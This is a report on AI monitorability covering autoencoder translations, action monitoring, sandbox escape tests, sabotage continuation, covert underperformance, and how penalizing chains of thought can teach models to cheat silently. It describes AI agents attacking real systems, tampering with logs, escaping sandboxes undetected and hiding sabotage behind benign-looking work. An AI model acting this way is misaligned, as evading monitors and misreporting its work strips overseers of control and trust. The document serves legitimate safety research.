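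Rebuilding the state from a description is a better test of whether the description fits the conversation than of whether each claim in it is true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used an autoencoder's own rebuilding model to compare descriptions. It ranked the right description above one of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. That is not clearly better than chance, given 35 such comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. This weakness matters because an overseer usually wants to know whether one particular claim is true, such as whether the model expects someone to check its work.

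### Text from brain activity

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brain scans. Tomoyasu Horikawa of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT told Scientific American that some earlier brain decoders used AI that could build sentences by itself, which made it hard to know whether the description came from the brain. Horikawa (2025), in *Mind Captioning*, tried to keep the text closer to the recordings:

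1. A language model turned captions of more than 2,000 short videos into lists of numbers representing their meaning.
2. Six people watched the videos during functional MRI scans, and a simple decoder learned to predict each caption's numbers from the brain activity.
3. For a new scan, software kept replacing words in a candidate text to bring its numbers closer to those predicted from the brain.

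According to Particle.news' *Mind-Captioning Study Turns fMRI Signals Into Coherent Text Descriptions*, text generated from people's fMRI signals was close enough to identify the video they were watching about half the time. When people recalled a video from memory, the text for the best individuals identified the right one out of 100 nearly 40% of the time, compared with 1% by guessing.

*Mind captioning* also reports that the method produced accurate, well-structured descriptions of what people were watching without using the brain's language network, so the text need not be a transcript of inner speech. This fits the evidence from aphasia. It is also encouraging for overseers because it suggests that software can describe in words content that a brain represents outside its language areas.

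Picking the right video from a set is easier than describing it correctly. A description that mentions a dog and a beach may identify the video even if it is wrong about what the dog did. Horikawa cautions that biases in the language model and the data could affect the results. Horikawa also says that researchers need to test contrasting scenes to confirm that the brain activity contains the structure in the sentences.

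### What a state is used for

A true translation can still omit the most important information. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that rebuilding an internal state only requires text that identifies it. In the Dallas example, "the Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both refer to Texas, but only the second indicates why Texas came up. The two phrases would still score equally if the rebuilding model recovered only Texas from each.

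In the cube puzzle, suppose that the user hopes the answer is F, which happens to be correct. A translation of one of the model's hidden states reads "F is on the right wall, opposite E." Here are two ways to continue it:

- "The model is using this to find the answer."
- "The model has already chosen F to please the user and is using this to justify it."

The sentence about F is true either way, and it may be enough for the model to rebuild the vector. A continuation improves the score when its words move the rebuilt vector closer to the original, which they can do whether or not they are true.

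To tell the two apart, researchers could have the model solve the same puzzle with G in place of F, record the matching state and insert it into the original run. If the model then answers "G", it is using the state to find the answer. If it still answers "F", the state probably doesn't determine the answer, though the model might have worked the answer out again from the net. Researchers could then remove the user's remark and see whether that changes anything.

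Ordinary behaviour gives a similar result. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd responses from language models and tested what caused them by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the model misread it in only 1 of 30.

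They then asked another language model to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The translations nearly always mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour. But when the edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's text explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

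Verbalizers have done better in tests where researchers trained an unusual secret into a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an auditing agent with an autoencoder could identify a model's hidden motive even without searching its training data. The word "chocolate" in a recipe reveals little by itself, but an auditor can test a description that connects it to exploiting a flaw in the model's training. Verbalizers are therefore a good source of suspicions, which an overseer still has to check by another method.

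### Visual content and the limits of wording

The Claude autoencoders score 0.6 to 0.8, which means they fail to recover 20% to 40% of the variation in hidden states. The missing part may be impossible to put into words, irrelevant to the model's behaviour, or too much to fit into a description of about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take seriously the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". They give the example of models with a hidden trigger for some behaviour, which may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it.

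Such gaps are likely when the content is spatial. The translation "F is closing the right-hand side" could be true of a picture-like state and still omit what the model needs to tell the right cube from its mirror image, as could the remarks of someone thinking aloud while folding a cube.

Researchers could measure how much this matters by replacing the state with one rebuilt from the words, as Engels and colleagues did with the logit lens. If the model still places F opposite E but starts accepting mirror images, the wording has lost something needed to solve the puzzle. If a longer description restores the model's accuracy, the content can be put into words, though perhaps too many for an overseer to read. If no description restores it, the translator may still be at fault, so this test could never prove that no adequate wording exists.

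Translating what a picture shows seems easier than translating the orientation of its parts. *LatentLens* finds that language models' internal states for image patches often match readable words. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) builds a lens from the parts of a model that read printed text in images, and finds that it also gives words for objects. Editing the states that this lens reads made a small Qwen model describe a picture of an ant as "an iPod resting on a green plant stem". *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) extends activation oracles to image generators, whose hidden states represent an unfinished picture.

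It is not clear whether anyone has tried a verbalizer on the latent visual tokens of models such as Mirage and Monet. These tokens could be harder to translate than ordinary image states. SIM-CoT's helper can write out the steps in a text model's vectors partly because training rewards vectors the helper can translate, but Mirage's training includes no such reward.

A fluent translation would also be misleading if the tokens' contents didn't affect the model's answers, as seems to be the case in several existing systems. A good model to test first would be the one that Viveiros and colleagues trained on pictures with the important region hidden. Its answers depend on its vectors, and the researchers know what the hidden region shows, so they could check a translation against the picture. They could also swap in vectors from a different picture and see whether the translation and the answer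 both change to match.

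## Choices about architecture, disclosure and the monitoring of actions

Probes and verbalizers help only if researchers interpret hidden states correctly, which is still difficult. To avoid this problem, an overseer can monitor a model's actions instead of its reasoning, and a developer can build and train models to keep long reasoning in readable text. Outsiders can then check whether the developer has done so.

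### Watching what an agent does

An AI agent acts by issuing commands, such as opening a file or sending a message, and software can record every one. An action monitor reads this record and can block a command or alert a person. It works the same way whether the agent reasoned in words, vectors or pictures.

Serious harm usually requires actions that leave a record, even if an agent plans them entirely in its hidden states. To copy itself out of its developer's control, for example, an agent has to find its own weights, get into another computer and send a very large file there.

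Actions can also be better evidence than reasoning. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A monitor that accepted this reasoning might have let the attack through, even though the commands were those of an attack whether or not the targets were real.

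A record of an agent's actions is only useful if someone reads it in time. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems in May. Independent researchers discovered the attack months later. The agent also must not be able to alter the record. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with their own logs, though their reasoning remained transparent when they did so.

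Long attacks are harder to hide than short ones. Suppose that each command in an attack has an independent 10% chance of alerting the monitor. The chance that an attack of n commands goes unnoticed is

(1 − 0.1)ⁿ,

which is 81% for two commands and 12% for twenty. Making the monitor more suspicious would catch more short attacks, but it would also raise more false alarms about honest agents, which issue far more commands.

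UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes tests in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The figure for a still newer model, whose developer UK AISI did not name, was 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

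The 45% comes from UK AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. Counting those, about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45) ended in an unnoticed escape. The 45% therefore does not show how often the model would escape in ordinary use, but the comparison with earlier models still suggests that action monitoring has become less effective against simple escapes.

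### What actions don't reveal

A model can deliberately underperform without issuing a suspicious command. If it reports two of the five security flaws in a program, the record of its actions looks the same whether it overlooked the other three or withheld them. OpenAI concluded in Astra's system card that it probably could not reliably catch the model underperforming covertly.

*Astra is hard to monitor* suggests checking whether a model's results are consistent with one another. It would be odd, for example, for a model to miss simple flaws of a kind it usually finds in harder programs. But models' abilities are often uneven, so this check is better at raising suspicions than confirming them.

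Motives are hard to detect when each action has an innocent explanation. UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7 never did. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued and the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage, the model's reasoning did not match the work it presented. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 5–8%.

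In those cases, the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as benign, so someone who saw only the work would have had much less reason to suspect sabotage. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, similarly reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

Overseers do better to monitor both an AI's reasoning and its actions. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) points out that an agent that can reason unseen could carefully plan less conspicuous actions. An agent whose actions nobody watched could do something blatant with hardly any planning.

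In practice, the monitor OpenAI uses for Astra has access to both. In one test, Astra had to work on a hidden mathematics problem alongside its main task, and a monitor with access to everything always detected the extra work. However, that monitor had been told to look for irrelevant mathematics, and a real overseer would often not know what to look for.

Monitoring everything takes extra compute, since a second model has to read all of an agent's work. Holding each command until the monitor approves it also slows the agent down.

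### Keeping the reasoning in text

A developer can decide not to build models that carry long chains of reasoning in vectors. This preserves the text that a monitor needs, though it doesn't detect misconduct. In September, Tomek Korbak wrote that if a leading company built one of its most advanced models with recurrence, or otherwise made it impossible to monitor, that day would be "one of the darkest" of this period in AI. He wanted developers to commit together to preventing it.

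A move away from models that think in natural language may be hard to reverse. Alex Mallen, whose comments appear in *Astra is hard to monitor*, thinks agents able to reason privately for a long time might learn concepts that people don't understand. They might also start communicating in vectors because it is more efficient. Going back to natural language would then be very difficult.

Limiting opaque computation would prevent a large, sudden loss of monitorability, but not the much smaller and more gradual decline that comes with better pretraining.

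*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) uses the term "monitorability tax" for the performance or training efficiency that developers give up to keep models monitorable. Nobody outside the companies knows how large this tax is for a leading model. Vectors keep information that a token discards. They also let training adjust the whole chain of computation directly, a process that choosing a token interrupts. Small models such as CODI became faster with vectors, but not consistently more accurate.

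A developer that alone accepts the drawbacks of keeping its models easy to monitor may lose customers to one that doesn't. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, argues that companies should want shared limits anyway, because nobody benefits from very capable models that could cause severe harm undetected. Such limits would benefit the industry as a whole, but each company would still gain by ignoring them while the others complied. A joint commitment therefore needs a way to check that companies keep it.

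Another argument is that reasoning in vectors could make models easier to interpret. An ordinary model's reasoning is spread over many layers and positions, and its text may be misleading. A model like Coconut passes its intermediate results through a few vectors at known positions, so researchers know where to look and can swap one vector for another, as Cywinski and colleagues did when they found the 8 and the 16 in a sum. Schulz accepts that a monitor could work with such a model if another system translated its vectors into text.

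This is a good reason to study small models of this kind, but not yet to rely on large ones. The vectors in large models may be much harder to read if those models do not learn from written solutions. A model that writes its reasoning also has hidden states, so researchers can examine them without giving up the text.

### Why penalizing bad thoughts can teach concealment

If a model's chain of thought reveals a plan to cheat, developers can train the model against such thoughts by basing part of its reward on a monitor's assessment of its chain of thought. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported the effects of this training in March 2025. According to Schulz's summary, it improved the model's performance and suppressed some of the unwanted behaviour, but it could also lead the model to keep misbehaving and stop writing about it.

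A simple example shows why. Suppose a model earns 1 point when its code passes a set of tests, and can pass them honestly half the time. It can also cheat and always pass. The developer then subtracts 1 point whenever the chain of thought mentions cheating:

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 1 | 0 |
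| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 1 |

Without a penalty for mentioning cheating, open and silent cheating earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the model to stop mentioning it. The penalty makes open cheating earn less than honest work, which could explain why some of the bad behaviour goes away. But silent cheating then earns the most, so training can also teach the model to cheat without mentioning it.

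Later work showed that training a model on its final answers can change its chain of thought, even if the developer doesn't grade the reasoning. Schulz describes research by Marks and colleagues on this effect, called "feedback spillover". It can happen because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns not to mention cheating in its answers may stop mentioning it in its reasoning too. It can also happen because reasoning that mentions cheating tends to lead to answers that mention it, so penalizing those answers makes that reasoning less common, even if the cheating continues.

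Selection can have a similar effect. If a developer fixes problems until its monitor finds no more and then releases the model, the remaining problems will be ones the monitor can't detect. Schulz also warns about rewarding shorter chains of thought. Companies have a commercial reason to do this because long reasoning is expensive, but it might lead a model to compress its reasoning until people can't follow it.

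Developers sometimes train on the reasoning by accident. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Anthropic did so, and suggests this may be why Claude models used to have more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's models. That explanation is unproven, and Astra has since caught up with the Claude models.

OpenAI's rule is not to supervise the reasoning process. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that the company hid the chain of thought in its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to protect it from pressure to look acceptable. Hiding it limits oversight, because users and outside researchers can't read it. The rule is also becoming harder to keep, because models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, many of which the company has to supervise.

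Schulz discusses several ways to reduce the pressure. One is to have one model write the reasoning and another write the answer, so that penalties for the answer do not change the reasoning model's weights. Another is to have a separate model paraphrase the chain of thought before the main model uses it, so that only its ordinary meaning gets through. Both need extra computation, and paraphrasing may lose useful details. Researchers had tested few such techniques when Schulz wrote, and in one experiment, two models trained to get hidden information past a paraphraser succeeded.

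### Letting outsiders check

When news of Astra's architecture broke, critics and OpenAI employees argued about it on social media with hardly any facts. Dean W. Ball, who writes about AI policy, compared this to arguing online about a company's finances instead of reading its audited accounts. He wants laws that establish independent audits of leading AI developers.

Redwood Research's proposal, published on 10 September 2026, suggests what companies could disclose, mainly opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation without a readable step. Companies would report it for every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier. This includes prototypes that they use only internally, because an unsuitable architecture is easier to abandon early in its development.

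Outsiders would verify the figures without seeing the architecture. They could interview employees, who could also report false statements to them directly. Redwood Research suggests expressing each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated by the same method. For example, if a company reported a depth twice that of Gemma 3 27B, anyone could work out that the limit was about 23,000 steps. Pachocki's statement that Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4 is less informative, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture.

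Measuring depth alone would miss some changes. Agents could share parts of their stored internal states, which would let them communicate in vectors while adding little depth. Training can also improve reasoning without a chain of thought, even if the architecture stays the same. Redwood Research therefore proposes that companies also describe how their agents communicate, and compare gains in ability without a chain of thought with gains in overall ability. If a new method greatly improved ability without a chain of thought but hardly changed overall ability, outsiders would have reason to look more closely.

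Under the proposal, companies would also share evidence about every six months on how monitorable their models are, including tests that try to make a model misbehave without its chain of thought showing it. Outside experts would see the full results, run their own experiments and publish their findings. Each company would publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that an architecture is safe, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

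Disclosure would require companies to reveal some trade secrets, which Redwood Research thinks the public interest justifies. A more basic limitation is that disclosure doesn't make a model easier to monitor, though it may discourage companies from giving up monitorability in the mistaken belief that their competitors already have.

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets from OpenAI's tests and the code for calculating g-mean². Other researchers can now run these tests on other models, although public tests may end up in training data.

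Independent evaluators could also work inside a company. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists claims that such evaluators should test, including that monitors cover every internal use of a model, that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. The last claim matters because companies often build monitors from their own internal models. OpenAI has agreed to a first pilot.

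### What developers and governments have said

Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its models behave in new situations, and in November the company described monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases. But Pachocki says OpenAI's ability to rely on the method is "progressively diminishing" because reasoning is being mixed with supervised communication, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and pretraining is improving.

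Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that can access a model's internals. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants companies' voluntary safety policies to become widely required for continued development, with auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing them. But he also argues that powerful AI is needed to defend against other AI, and OpenAI is still working towards models that improve themselves.

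In Astra's system card, OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. *Astra is hard to monitor* calls this an informal commitment and criticises it as vague because OpenAI does not name the limit. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a later model has crossed it.

Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网科技, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

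Britain's prime minister committed the government in September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI systems. According to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, the institute will work with developers on good practice, which may later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements. This is quicker to begin than legislation, but it depends on the cooperation of companies whose systems may perform worse if they comply.

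### A safety case in two parts

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The simplest kind argues that the system isn't capable of causing one. Schulz wanted an argument that would still work for models that are capable of it when they can write out their reasoning:

1. Without its chain of thought, the model cannot carry out the dangerous task.
2. If the model uses its chain of thought to work out how to carry out the task, a monitor will detect this.
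3. So the model cannot carry out the task undetected.

This argument does not require a fully faithful chain of thought. The model may write irrelevant things or reason silently about harmless matters. But each version of the argument covers only one danger, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, so a developer would need other versions to cover the rest.

Researchers can test the first premise by giving a model dangerous tasks and preventing it from writing out its reasoning. They will overestimate what the model can do without written reasoning if it can still work through the task in its answer. Allowing the model too little computation will lead them to underestimate this ability, since even meaningless extra tokens helped Astra with mathematics.

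Recent results weaken the first premise most directly. Astra can solve much longer mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could. Escaping from a data centre is a very different task and probably takes much longer, so the premise may still be true of the worst dangers. But the safety margin is now smaller, and there are fewer tasks that models clearly cannot do without written reasoning.

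The evidence for the premise has also weakened. That evidence is a model's failure at the dangerous tasks, but a model that fails on purpose produces the same result. Schulz warned that this could be a critical weakness, and the warning is more pressing now that OpenAI has admitted it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming.

The second premise has held up better for long reasoning. UK AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI likewise found no case in which Astra hid reasoning that a task required. The premise is more doubtful for shorter reasoning. Schulz also sets a demanding standard for models in wide use, that no prompt should enable them to evade the monitor, and passing a handful of tests cannot show that a model meets it.

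The two premises also leave a gap between them. A model that relies on innocent-looking notes, like the revolutionary who writes down train times, could fail the test of silent ability and still write nothing that a monitor would flag. To cover this case, researchers would have to test what a model can do when it writes only what an honest model might write.

Schulz also considers reading the chain of thought before release to find out whether a model has dangerous tendencies. This works only if the model behaves in tests as it would in use. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test, and that Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. If a model suspects it is being tested, a clean record is weaker evidence of how it will behave when it thinks it is unobserved.

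If a model can carry out a dangerous task without readable reasoning, Schulz's argument does not apply to that task, and the developer needs a separate safety case for it. For escapes, that case could rest on cutting off the network connections the model would need. UK AISI's sandbox results suggest that a developer should not rely on an action monitor alone, at least for escapes that take a few simple steps.
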